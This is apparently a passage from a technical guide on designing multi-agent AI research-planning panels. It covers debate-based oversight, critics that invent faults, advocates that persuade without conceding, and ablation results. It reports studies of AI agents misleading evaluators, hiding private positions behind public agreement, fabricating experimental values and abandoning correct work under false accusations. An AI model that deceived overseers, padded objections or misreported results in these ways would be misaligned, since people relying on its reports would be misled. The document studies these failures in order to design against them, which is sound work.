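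In 2024, Brown-Cohen and others avoided the problem by requiring debaters to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. That gives up the main advantage of debate, that the judge has to look at only a small part of the argument.

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead relieves the opponent of having to find the false step. The prover divides a claim into subclaims, and the opponent, called the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and argues that its probability is too high or too low. They debate that subclaim in the same way until they reach something the judge can check. If neither side can find a mistake in the probabilities, the estimator wins.

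This makes it harder for a dishonest prover to hide a flaw, but it also defeats some correct arguments. To be sure of winning, an honest prover needs a "stable" argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 100 independent steps are all true. If each step has a probability of 0.99, the conclusion has a probability of 0.37, but at 0.98 per step it falls to 0.13. Suppose another conclusion has three independent lines of support, any of which would be enough. If each has a probability of 0.70, the conclusion has a probability of 0.973, and at 0.69 it is still 0.970. Small errors in the judge's probabilities therefore matter much more for the first argument than for the second.

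Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover, even if the argument is unstable. They corrected the main theorem after finding an error in the original definition of stability, and their July 2026 version contains the new definition. The theorem is about debaters trained to win, so it gives no guarantee for agents that only follow a prompt.

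Ordinary debate also assumes that one side is arguing for the right answer. A planning panel can easily break this assumption, because all the assigned positions may be wrong. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, do without it for results that would stay the same if a small share ε of the answers behind them changed. A wrong result of this kind must rest on more than a share ε of wrong answers. The chance that k random checks miss them all is therefore less than

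$$(1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

With ε = 0.05, 22 checks bring this below one third, whether the result depends on a thousand answers or a million. Another part of the protocol makes sure the answers lead to the claimed result.

Guan and colleagues also return the model to an earlier saved state before each question, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another. A designer can imitate this by questioning an agent about each citation in a separate copy of the same session. The copies must not share notes, or the agent could still coordinate its answers.

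### Working with a less capable synthesiser

A synthesiser may have less knowledge than the panel even when all the models are recent. By default, pAI/MSc's counsel mode includes Claude Opus 4.6 on the panel but uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a tier below it, as the synthesiser. The panel's agents may also have spent hours searching sources that the synthesiser hasn't read.

The synthesiser can ask the agents to narrow each dispute to a source, a calculation or a measurement, and check that, so that it doesn't have to choose the best plan from the arguments alone. If an agent's case depends on dozens of steps that nobody can check, the agent should have to find a shorter argument or propose a test. The synthesiser can check a random sample of the citations behind a conclusion if the conclusion would survive a few mistakes, but if the plan depends on one theorem, it has to check that theorem.

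Access to outside evidence can greatly change a reviewing agent's scores. Gottweis and colleagues had Co-Scientist's reviewing agent rate the novelty of ideas from published papers, which should have scored low. The agent gave them an average of 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it.

Judging whether a new idea is correct is harder. In another test on recent papers, Gottweis and colleagues measured how often a correct idea received a higher review score than an incorrect one. This happened 52.1 per cent of the time with ordinary reviews and 59.7 per cent with reviews that used feedback from earlier debates, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote those reviews, and newer models may do better, but reviews this unreliable are a poor substitute for even a small experiment.

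### When to run a small experiment

A good experiment for settling a disagreement is one where the two sides predict different results. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes a system that chooses experiments based on what they would reveal about competing explanations. Co-Scientist, by contrast, relies on a language model's judgement to choose between hypotheses.

Suppose two explanations are equally likely. An experiment that gives a positive result 90 per cent of the time under either explanation can't help choose between them. Another experiment gives a positive result 90 per cent of the time under the first explanation and 20 per cent under the second. A positive result raises the probability of the first explanation from 50 to 82 per cent, and a negative result lowers it to 11 per cent.

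Google researchers have since used Co-Scientist with a partly automated reactor to design a safe way of making MXenes, a family of layered materials (Schmidgall et al., *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, 2026). The reactor produced a layered material with important structural similarities to the intended one.

An experiment can only settle a question if the people or agents running it act on the result. In the unaided run of the cross-validation study by Liu and colleagues, for example, all eight methods showed zero bias. An automatic checker detected that the conditions were identical, but the run continued. The resulting paper passed the check for invented numbers, because the zeros were real measurements, but it scored 4 out of 10.

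The guided run scored 8. Its instructions were to confirm that the methods gave different results, keep within the time limit, and claim only what the logs supported. The system reported differences among nine procedures.

Liu and colleagues already ask for a pilot in their prompt for writing experiment code. The pilot uses two conditions and three to five random seeds to check that the main measure varies. A planning panel should require such a pilot to pass before the full experiment starts, because an agent can ignore a printed warning.

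### Where human decisions help most

Liu and colleagues also tested how much human involvement their system needs. They ran it from idea to finished paper on ten machine learning topics under seven schedules of human input, using scripted interventions in place of live researchers. The papers received scores from 1 to 10, with 5 or more counting as acceptance.

| Points at which the system received input | Number of points | Valid papers, out of 10 | Mean quality | Accepted papers |
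|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Three fixed checkpoints | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Three points before the experiments | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Three points after the experiments | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Six chosen points, before and after | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Boundaries between phases | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

The six chosen points were literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design, analysis of results, the draft and the final quality check. Input at all 23 stages produced worse papers, which Liu and colleagues attribute to noise from approvals that contained no information. (They also give higher counts elsewhere, with 19 interventions for the six-point schedule and 29 for approval at every stage.)

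With only ten topics, some of these differences may be luck. In a separate test on the same topics, Liu and colleagues ran the system three times without human input and kept the best paper. The average score was 5.62, higher than with approval at every stage. Scripted advice at six points still scored much higher, but it may be clearer and more timely than what a busy researcher would provide.

Guidance before the experiments raised the average paper's score by only 0.25 points compared with no guidance. On one topic, it did make the experiment feasible by cutting it from 240 combinations of conditions to 60. But Liu and colleagues explain that a feasible plan didn't stop the system from making unsupported claims later. The final paper's score is therefore a rather indirect measure of the plan.

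This suggests that a planning panel should ask people a few specific questions instead of asking them to approve every step. People should decide what the project is for and see any objection that could stop it. The synthesiser can handle an agreed change to a sample size without them.

### Settling the worked example

The team studying filtered outputs can do 12 training runs and 100 hours of checking, but its three agents asked for 28 runs and 140 hours. Before the synthesiser can settle their disagreements, it has to work out whether each one is about facts, wording or values. It can start by asking whether the agents would still disagree if they knew how every experiment would turn out. If not, the disagreement is about facts. If so, the synthesiser can replace any disputed word with what each agent wants to measure. If the disagreement then disappears, it was about wording, and otherwise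 it is about values.

| Disagreement | Kind | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can people check paragraph-length answers consistently? | Fact | A pilot test |
| Should the training runs look for the best filter, or show whether filtering works at all? | Value | A priority stated by the team |
| Has a model with fewer wrong answers but more refusals reduced its errors? | Mostly wording | Separate counts of right, wrong and refused answers |

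The Practitioner's brief already contains a test for the question of fact, in which two people check the same fifty paragraphs and may disagree about at most one claim in ten. At twelve minutes per paragraph for each checker, this pilot takes 20 hours of work in total. If the checkers disagree about 24 of 400 claims, or 6 per cent, the Practitioner can keep the paragraphs. The plan can also use the Explainer's short questions, because software can mark the responses against the known answers.

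The Practitioner wants to use the training runs to compare three filters on two sizes of model, while the Explainer wants to use them to find out whether the filter causes any improvement. A pilot can't settle this disagreement, because both agents could be right about what their experiments would show. The synthesiser therefore asks the team, which replies: "First find out whether filtering reduces errors. Look for the best filter afterwards."

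The argument about errors comes from the earlier example of a model that gave fewer wrong answers but refused 20 questions in 100. The Practitioner and the Sceptic can describe that result differently and both be correct, so the plan reports the number of right answers, wrong answers and refusals. The team still has to decide which result would be good enough, and it requires fewer wrong answers and at least as many right ones. This model would fail because its right answers fell from 70 to 56.

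Before any training, the team should also check that its two main conditions really differ. In the earlier figures, the filter kept 60 answers, 6 of them wrong. An unfiltered set of the same size would contain about 18 wrong answers. If the filter did no better than chance, both sets would contain about 18, and the comparison could repeat the mistake in the cross-validation study.

The final decomposition is:

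| Step | Sub-problem | Depends on | Training runs | Checking hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Measure how many kept and removed answers are right. Stop if the kept answers are no more accurate. | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Have two people check the same fifty paragraphs. | – | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | Train the smaller model on filtered answers and on equally many unfiltered ones, four times each. | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | Test the original model and the eight trained ones on short questions about new topics. Have people check 30 paragraphs from each without knowing which model wrote them. | 2, 3 | 0 | 54 |
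| 5a | If filtering helped, repeat the comparison on the larger model, twice for each kind of training data. | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 5b | If it didn't, train the smaller model four times on answers that match the answer key. | 4 | 4 | 24 |

The team will carry out only one of steps 5a and 5b, so the whole plan needs twelve runs and 98 hours. Before step 3, the team should decide how large a drop in errors would count as filtering having helped. The smallest drop the Practitioner considers worthwhile is a sensible threshold, provided it is larger than the differences between repeated runs.

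No single agent proposed this plan. The Explainer supplied the main comparison, whose four repetitions also provide the Sceptic's measure of chance variation. If filtering works, the Practitioner gets a test on a larger model. If it doesn't, step 5b shows whether a perfect filter would have helped.

The plan's main omission is the Practitioner's comparison of three filters. The synthesiser should record that it left this out because of the team's priority, not because anyone had shown the comparison was a bad idea. If filtering works on both sizes of model, the comparison would be a natural next project.

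## When agents serve their role at the expense of the task

In that example, the Sceptic raised only objections it could support, and the Practitioner's comparison of filters could wait. Real agents may behave worse. A Sceptic can meet its goal by raising more objections than the plan deserves, and an advocate can win the argument for a poor plan. Both are examples of role over-optimisation, in which an agent meets its assigned goal but makes the shared result worse.

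### Why a narrow goal and the task come apart

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several duties, only some of which their employer can measure. If a school pays teachers by test scores, the teachers have a reason to spend less time on what the tests leave out, such as encouraging curiosity. When two duties compete for a worker's attention, a larger bonus for the measured one reduces effort on the other. The best contract may then be a fixed wage with no bonus.

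A Sceptic's goal is similarly incomplete. It rewards finding faults but does not penalise removing a sound sub-problem by mistake. This hardly matters at first, because the first few objections find real faults and so improve the plan, but it matters once the real faults run out.

Suppose a plan has ten parts, two of them flawed, and the designer tells the critic to find five faults. The critic objects to both flawed parts and three sound ones, so its precision, the share of its objections that are right, is 40 per cent. If the synthesiser deletes all five parts, the plan loses its two flaws but also three of its eight sound parts.

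Let removing a flaw be worth L to the project, and let losing a good part cost G. Deleting all five parts changes the plan's value by 2L − 3G, so obeying the critic beats ignoring it only if L is more than one and a half times G. In general, an objection that is right with probability p is worth acting on without a further check only if

$$pL > (1-p)G, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{G}{L+G}.$$

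The critic's goal has no such threshold. Every extra objection counts in its favour, even one that is almost certainly wrong.

| Flawed parts, out of ten | Instruction | Flawed parts named | Sound parts named | Precision | Good parts lost if all named parts go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Find five faults | 2 | 3 | 40% | 3 of 8 |
| 2 | Report what you can support | 2 | 1 | 67% | 1 of 8 |
| 0 | Find five faults | 0 | 5 | 0% | 5 of 10 |

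A designer would have to test the middle row's assumption that the looser instruction removes two of the false objections. The last row requires no such assumption, because a critic that must name five faults in a perfect plan has to invent all five. A quota therefore does the most damage to the best plans.

Designers can overlook this problem too. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a system in which critics check other agents' work, and reports that errors got past all the critics in 41 of 522 sessions. The system's builders did not measure how often the critics objected to sound work, and they list this as a limitation.

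It matters whether an agent was given its role in a prompt or learned it through training. A prompted agent may overplay its role because its instructions require a certain kind of output. For example, a prompt that Toback recommends in *Using an AI "Council" to Improve Reasoning, Verification, and Decision-Making* includes the instruction that "each role must identify at least two concerns or objections". The council has five roles besides the synthesiser, so it must produce at least ten concerns or objections about any document, however good. The designer can fix this by rewriting that one sentence.

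Training an agent on its role's reward can cause a problem that is harder to fix, because it can strengthen tactics that nobody intended. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training on human approval made models better at convincing evaluators who had little time, but no better at the tasks. A new prompt may not remove a habit learned this way, so the developer has to change what earns the reward.

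### Critics that invent faults

OpenAI measured this problem with CriticGPT, a model that reviews code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to put subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and then rate critiques of it, and they trained CriticGPT on those ratings. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review. But it also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did.

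Longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug, but also a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the length to catch more real bugs or report fewer false ones, but they did not know which balance would be best. *MMPCBench* (2026) reports the same trade-off in newer models that look for flaws in questions and images.

Explaining a verdict can also make a critic harsher. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) asked GPT-4o whether 533 supposedly correct programs met their requirements. GPT-4o rejected 184 when asked only for a verdict and 451 when it also had to explain. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study in November with six current models. The later results are much less alarming, partly because many of the supposedly correct programs were wrong.

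| Reviewers and labels | Correct programs rejected, verdict only | With an explanation and a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, labels corrected again | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Farrag found that one benchmark's tests never ran, so they could not show whether a program worked. A search for counterexamples then revealed more defects in programs that had passed the audit. In one group of 39 programs with newly confirmed defects, a reviewer had already identified the defect in 29. A designer who discards every objection that contradicts the accepted answer would lose correct objections like these.

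Even a low rate of false objections can be a problem if most of the work is sound. At the corrected rates, a reviewer that explains and fixes 100 programs, 10 of them faulty, would reject about ten faulty programs and five sound ones. If only 2 were faulty, it would reject about two faulty programs and six sound ones. The share of its rejections that were correct would fall from two in three to one in four, simply because the programs had improved.

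AI reviewers of research papers do fairly well on this measure. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They rated 82 to 86 per cent of the AI reviewers' criticisms correct, compared with 92 per cent for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79 per cent for the worst. The AI reviewers' correct criticisms were also more often important, but a recurring weakness was inflating minor issues. The prompt asked for up to five criticisms, and no AI review had fewer than two. That may be padding, although most manuscripts have at least two flaws.

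Some apparent false alarms may again be valid criticisms that are missing from the answer key. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a panel that looks for limitations in research papers. Its developers examined 100 of the panel's criticisms that matched nothing in the answer key. They judged 67 valid or plausible and only 13 plainly wrong, though they were assessing their own system.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, counted the false objections that twelve systems raised to 30 recent preprints. For most systems, fewer than one objection in ten was clearly false. Mathematical objections were much less reliable. Among those from the leading models, 30 per cent were false for astrophysics papers and 67 per cent for machine learning papers, compared with 3 per cent of general objections. These figures may be unfair to some reviewers, because the team checked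 the mathematical objections with a component of its own reviewing system. Still, a synthesiser should be slow to drop a theorem just because a critic says the proof won't work.

A false objection does harm when another agent acts on it. In a case from *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a reviewer rejected 17, the correct answer to a geometry problem, and gave a confident but mistaken reason. The other agent then changed the answer to 7.

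*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how 14 models respond to being blamed for a problem. Each agent began with work that the researchers had verified, then received a message that blamed this work for a later problem without saying what to change. The saved files supported the work, but the agent had no access to the facts needed to settle the matter. The worst model damaged the work in 60 per cent of runs. Stronger models often damaged it even after finding the evidence in its favour. The study used software and office tasks, and the agents could not check the accusations, so the rate for research plans could be quite different.

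Invented faults are easiest to spot when you compare a critic's objections across several plans. A critic that returns five objections to every plan is probably filling a quota. Another warning sign is an objection that would fit almost any project, such as "the sample may not be representative", when the critic doesn't name a group that the sample leaves out.

### Advocates that persuade and never concede

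An agent that defends a plan can do more harm than a critic, because the synthesiser may adopt the whole plan. In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) put one agent designed to mislead into a group debate. It used coherent, confident arguments instead of technical tricks. The group's accuracy fell by 10 to 40 per cent, and agreement on wrong answers rose by more than 30 per cent. Adding agents, debate rounds or simple warnings in the prompt did not reliably help.

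Bad arguments looked more credible when the agent wrote several and kept the best, and when it was given retrieved documents to cite, even poor ones. Both are common ways of improving an agent's answers. A planning advocate isn't normally instructed to deceive, so these figures are close to a worst case. But an advocate told only to get its plan adopted has the same reason to pick the most convincing of ten arguments, whether or not it is the most accurate.

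An agent can also gain influence by rarely changing its position. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models discussed photographs of plants. Grok-4.20-Fast changed its verdict in 1.3 per cent of cases and was among the least accurate of the three. Yet the other two models cited its reasoning 446 times when they changed their verdicts, while it cited theirs 27 times. Nobody had told Grok to hold its position. A brief that does so could produce the same pattern in a model that would normally respond to the others' arguments.

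In a transcript, an overstating advocate tends to become more certain without adding a source or a calculation. An agent that never concedes goes on defending a claim after somebody has produced the very evidence that its brief names as a reason to give way. Firmness alone is not a fault, since an agent that is right should hold out. (Agents that give way too easily are a separate problem, covered with the running of the exchange, and paid advocates who hide evidence came up with the economics.)

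### Stories that outrun the evidence

Abdelmoneum and colleagues give one agent in their persona council, the Narrative Architect, the goal of finding the strongest story. This is a reasonable job to assign, because a project needs a question that readers care about. But the agent can also strengthen a story by making its claims broader, more surprising and less qualified, none of which makes them more likely to be true.

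In the project on filtered outputs, such an agent might propose the headline "Models can teach themselves to stop making things up". The agreed plan measures right answers, wrong answers and refusals on short questions and a few hundred paragraphs. It could show that filtering reduced errors on that material, but it couldn't support the headline. The agent might then favour experiments that suit the headline, for example by dropping the count of refusals because it complicates the message.

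Nobody seems to have measured whether the Narrative Architect does this. The closest evidence concerns finished papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a test in which automated reviewers accepted 10 of 37 papers written by agents, and reports that 59 per cent of the accepted papers contained fabricated or unsupported claims. That percentage cannot be a share of ten papers, so one of the figures must be wrong or count something else. If the 59 per cent is even roughly right, automated reviewers can't be relied on to catch overstated claims.

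A designer can check a story before running any experiments by asking the agent for two abstracts, one for each possible result. If the agent can describe an interesting paper only when filtering works, or if both abstracts reach the same conclusion, the story does not depend on the evidence. Limiting the agent's authority also helps. The agent can propose the question and the order of presentation, but each claim should come with an experiment that could prove it wrong.

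### Goals that nobody assigned

Agents can also pursue goals that come from their social setting. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (July 2026) had pairs of agents discuss whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. The prompts described the agents' jobs and their relationship, but did not tell them to agree, persuade or win. At every turn, each agent gave a public answer and one it was told would stay confidential.

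The public and private positions of the agent under study differed in 2.8 per cent of turns when it had no further context. They differed in 39.9 per cent of turns when the researchers added a reason to avoid disagreement, such as a past favour or a future grant that depended on the other agent. Social details that supported the agent's own position had no such effect. In one confidential answer, an agent explained that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence".

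Under this pressure, the two answers differed in about nine turns out of ten for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about one in ten for Claude Opus 4.6. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not treat the confidential answer as the agent's true belief, because it is also an output written for a particular audience. They did not test any remedies.

The low rate without added context suggests that job titles alone do little harm in a panel. The danger comes from details that make one agent depend on another, as when the theoretical agent is a young researcher who needs the practical agent's support for a grant. Such details make a role more lifelike, but they also give the agent a reason to agree that has nothing to do with the plan. A designer who suspects this can prompt the agent for its recommendation again, telling it that the other agents will not see the answer. If the private recommendation differs from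 the public one, the public one needs checking.

### Team B

People also serve a role at the expense of the task, though the best-known example in intelligence work is disputed. In 1976, some American officials and outside experts thought the CIA's yearly estimates of Soviet nuclear forces were too optimistic. George H. W. Bush, then head of the CIA, let panels of outsiders study the agency's data and write competing estimates. "Team B" usually refers to the panel on Soviet strategic objectives, led by the historian Richard Pipes. The organisers deliberately chose members who took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the CIA's analysts did.

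The panel concluded that the analysts had focused too much on counting weapons and had assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did. It argued that Moscow was seeking superiority and the ability to win such a war. Pipes defended the exercise in *Commentary* in 1986, arguing that the official estimates had neglected Soviet intentions and that outsiders were needed to challenge the assumptions the analysts shared. Defenders can also point out that American estimates in the 1960s predicted fewer missiles than Moscow went on to build. A one-sided panel is also easier to justify when the official estimate already presents another view.

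The Senate's intelligence committee objected in 1978 that the choice of the panel's members had largely settled the outcome in advance. Cahn and Prados noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1993 that the panel had expected about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the Soviet Union had about 235. The panel also found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst and diplomat, concluded that the panel's corrections to the official estimates had been wrong on several important points, always overstating the threat.

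Pipes had a good case that the estimates needed a challenge, but the critics are more convincing on most of the specific predictions. The submarine passage is the clearest warning for a designer. If failing to find a system counts as possible evidence that it is hidden, no search can count against the claim that it exists. The Sceptic's brief in the worked example avoids this by requiring the Sceptic to name the result that would show it was wrong.

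Team B's members largely believed what they argued rather than playing an assigned part, so real dissent is no protection if the organisers recruit it from only one side. No panel argued that the official estimates were already too alarming, although a CIA review in 1989 found that those written between 1974 and 1986 had overstated how fast Soviet forces would modernise. The two sides were also badly matched when they met. CIA participants later complained that their mostly junior analysts had faced experienced debaters such as Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence.

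### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest remedy is to state the shared goal alongside the role. The Sceptic's brief could include: "The panel needs a plan that answers the team's question within its budget. Do not press an objection if acting on it would make that plan worse." The agent still has its own goal, so the wording should not suggest that it may drop an objection just to reach agreement.

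There is little direct evidence on this. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, an agent leading a team had an adviser that promoted wrong solutions. The leader was told to find the correct solution and warned about the adviser, and changing the leader's instructions strongly affected the results. Because that experiment concerns the agent that hears the argument, it does not show that an advocate with a shared goal would argue more honestly.

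Another remedy is to give credit only for objections that an independent check later upholds. Suppose the critic gains 1 point for an upheld objection and loses c points for a rejected one. An objection that is right with probability p is then worth raising only if

$$p - (1-p)c > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If the designer sets c equal to G/L, this is the threshold above which acting on the objection helps the plan. When a flaw does twice as much harm as a good part does good, c is 0.5, and the critic should report any objection it thinks has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. A developer can use this score as a reward in training. For a prompted agent, the designer can put the threshold in the instructions, though the agent may misjudge how likely its objections are to be right.

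CriticGPT's results give some support for crediting critics when they find known faults. Because the contractors knew where the planted bugs were, they could more easily tell which critiques had found real bugs. After training on their ratings, CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT did. Models trained only on critiques of unaltered code performed much worse in automated tests. A team that tests candidate Sceptics on old plans could likewise plant flaws in those plans.

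The check has to rest on more than the judge's opinion, or the critic will earn credit for being persuasive. Farrag tested a filter that runs a reviewer's proposed fix and the original program on the same inputs. The filter reduced false rejections of correct Python programs from 12.5 to 8.6 per cent, but it also reversed 11 correct rejections of faulty programs. A planning panel can't run a plan this way, so it has to check the source or calculation that comes with each objection.

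Critics should also be free to report no fault. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let a critic agree or disagree with a proposed answer before a weaker model judged it. In three of five pairs of models, adding the critic cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with hearing only the proposer, with little change in how many right answers it rejected. So a critic can be useful without being told to object. The researchers did not test a critic that always had to object, so the results don't show how much the freedom to agree contributed. The AI reviews of scientific papers also suggest that critics may still list many faults when they are allowed to list few.

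A separate pass can then remove unsupported objections. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises a list of concerns about a paper and treats missed faults and unfair criticisms as separate risks. The system reduced major unfair criticism from 15.5 to 8.1 per cent while staying within a preset limit on how many more major faults it could miss. A planning panel should also measure both risks.

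Swapping roles helps show whether a plan won on its merits or because its advocate argued well. Suppose model X defends the theorem against model Y and wins, and the two then swap, so that X defends the experiments. If the theorem wins again, that is some evidence that it is the better plan. If X wins again, the result probably depends on X's skill at arguing. Each exchange should start in a new session, so that neither model can see its earlier arguments. None of the studies here tests whether swapping leads to better research plans, and it means running the exchange twice.

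Some evidence supports replacing the critic during a long exchange. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes agents that tried to solve open mathematical problems. On one problem, a critic that had followed the earlier work accepted incomplete solutions at seven points, while a fresh critic rejected all of them. A fresh critic can also be wrong. On another problem, the system's critic rejected the solution at every stage, although human referees judged it correct apart from minor revisions.

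The synthesiser, the agent that settles the disagreement, should have no side of its own and must check what the other agents tell it. In the two pairs of models that a critic did not help, Elasky and colleagues found that judges checked less when there was a critic. One judge had verified the answer for itself in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. The critic in these two pairs was also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so there was little to gain from listening to it. Before using a critic, a designer should compare its accuracy with that of the synthesiser working alone.

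The synthesiser should also screen the critic's objections before they reach the agent whose plan is being criticised. Mao and colleagues found that a gate on agents' changes reduced the harm from false accusations by 74 per cent, though it relied on signals from their benchmark that an ordinary project would not have. On a panel, the software can hold every objection until the synthesiser has checked it, and pass on only those that pass the check.

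How it words what it passes on may matter too. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), models sometimes abandoned correct answers after a message telling them they had been wrong. In a test on two of the models, neither did so when the message criticised their reasoning without saying the answer was wrong. The test used only 20 correct answers per model, but the change in wording is easy to try. For example, "Does the plan count refusals separately from wrong answers?" gives the other agent something to check, whereas "your evaluation is wrong" mostly prompts it to start changing things.

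## Testing whether the opposition helped

The closest published test of a planning panel comes from AutoResearchClaw, the system with the Innovator, Pragmatist and Contrarian. Liu and colleagues ran the full system on ten machine learning topics without human input, then ran versions with parts removed. Each version made three attempts at every topic, and the researchers kept the best-scoring one.

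| Version | Topics with a finished paper | Mean quality, out of 10 | Papers scoring 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 | 5.62 | 3 |
| Without debate | 10 | 4.25 | 1 |
| Without repair of failed experiments | 6 | 4.83 | 1 |
| Without lessons from earlier runs | 9 | 5.14 | 2 |
| Without checks for invented numbers | 10 | 5.48 | 5 |
| Without debate or repair | 4 | 3.47 | 0 |

Removing debate lowered quality by 1.37 points, more than removing any other single part. Liu and colleagues report p = 0.003, so a difference this large would be very unlikely if debate had no effect. But they don't name the test or say whether it compared ten topics or thirty runs. Runs on the same topic tend to get similar scores, so treating them as independent would make the p-value too small.

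The number of accepted papers, those scoring at least 5, fell from three to one, which could easily be luck. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.58. Both versions worked on the same topics, but a test that uses this pairing would still give a p-value of at least 0.5.

The quality scores probably come from the system itself. Liu and colleagues don't say who scored the papers in the ablation, but the scores in their case study come from the system's own "quality gate". When they checked the ablation's papers by hand, they looked only for invented numbers. Without its checks for invented numbers, the system had five accepted papers instead of three, but three of the five contained values that no experiment had produced. A scorer that accepts such papers might also score a paper higher because debate made it sound more careful.

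Keeping the best of three attempts makes it hard to compare debate with trying again. In the single runs described earlier, the full system averaged 4.03 over the eight papers it completed. Keeping the best of three raised the average by about 1.6 points, slightly more than debate did. Three attempts without debate scored a little higher than one attempt with it. This comparison is rough, because the single runs completed fewer topics. But debate takes extra computation, and Liu and colleagues did not test a version without debate that used the same extra computation in another way.

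A system can also do well in a best-of-three contest just because its scores vary more. Suppose two systems both average 4 points per attempt, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of three attempts will average about 4.8 for the first system and 5.7 for the second.

The ablation removed both the panel that debates hypotheses and the panel that discusses the results. Liu and colleagues credit both panels, but the results panel could account for most of the difference. In a separate comparison with AI Scientist v2, AutoResearchClaw had its largest proportional lead in analysing results.

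AutoResearchClaw divides up the research problem in its second stage, where it lists at least four sub-questions in order of priority, without any debate. Neither panel divides up the problem, so the ablation is no evidence for the claim by Abdelmoneum and colleagues that opposed goals produce better decompositions. The ablation also didn't include a panel with the same number of agents and one shared goal, so it can't separate the effect of opposition from the effect of having several agents.

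### Ablations in other research systems

In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that writes research proposals. Three expert agents each start with a summary of a different line of research. They propose and revise ideas over several rounds while a moderator merges their work and a critic reviews the drafts. For the ablation, one agent received all three summaries and had to write, review and revise the proposal in a single response. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the proposals on 30 topics. A score of 50 in this table means a version did as well as the full system, with ties counting as half a win.

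| Version | Novelty | Expected effectiveness | Feasibility | Average of five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no debate | 19.2 | 11.7 | 51.7 | 33.0 |
| Experts with paper abstracts instead of summaries | 41.7 | 45.0 | 55.0 | 47.3 |
| Experts with summaries written from the model's memory | 43.3 | 50.8 | 51.7 | 49.5 |

The single agent's losses on novelty and effectiveness are too large to be due to chance. But it had only one response, while the experts had several rounds, so the extra computation could explain much of the difference. Changing what the experts knew made little difference to the average, which suggests that repeated criticism and revision helped more than the experts' different knowledge. If so, a single agent with as many chances to revise might have caught up. The experts also did not have opposed goals.

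*Deep Ideation* (2025) describes a system that builds ideas from a network of scientific concepts. The average score was 3.59 without the critic and 3.71 without the step that replaces unsuitable concepts, so the critic seems to have mattered more. *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (2026) reports that when a system was reduced to one agent, its ideas were slightly more novel and varied but lower in quality.

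VirSci, a simulated community of scientists that Kong and colleagues include in their survey, scored 5.24 for novelty, compared with 4.94 for AI Scientist, a single-agent system. The two systems also differ in design, so the number of agents is only one possible reason for the gap.

Removing an agent can have a large effect if no other agent does its work well. *PublicAgent* (2025) describes a system for answering questions from public data, with separate agents for clarifying the question, finding data, analysing it and reporting. Without the analysis agent, the system lost 76 to 100 per cent of comparisons with the full version, depending on the model. These agents cooperate, so the result shows that the analysis mattered, but not whether opposition helps.

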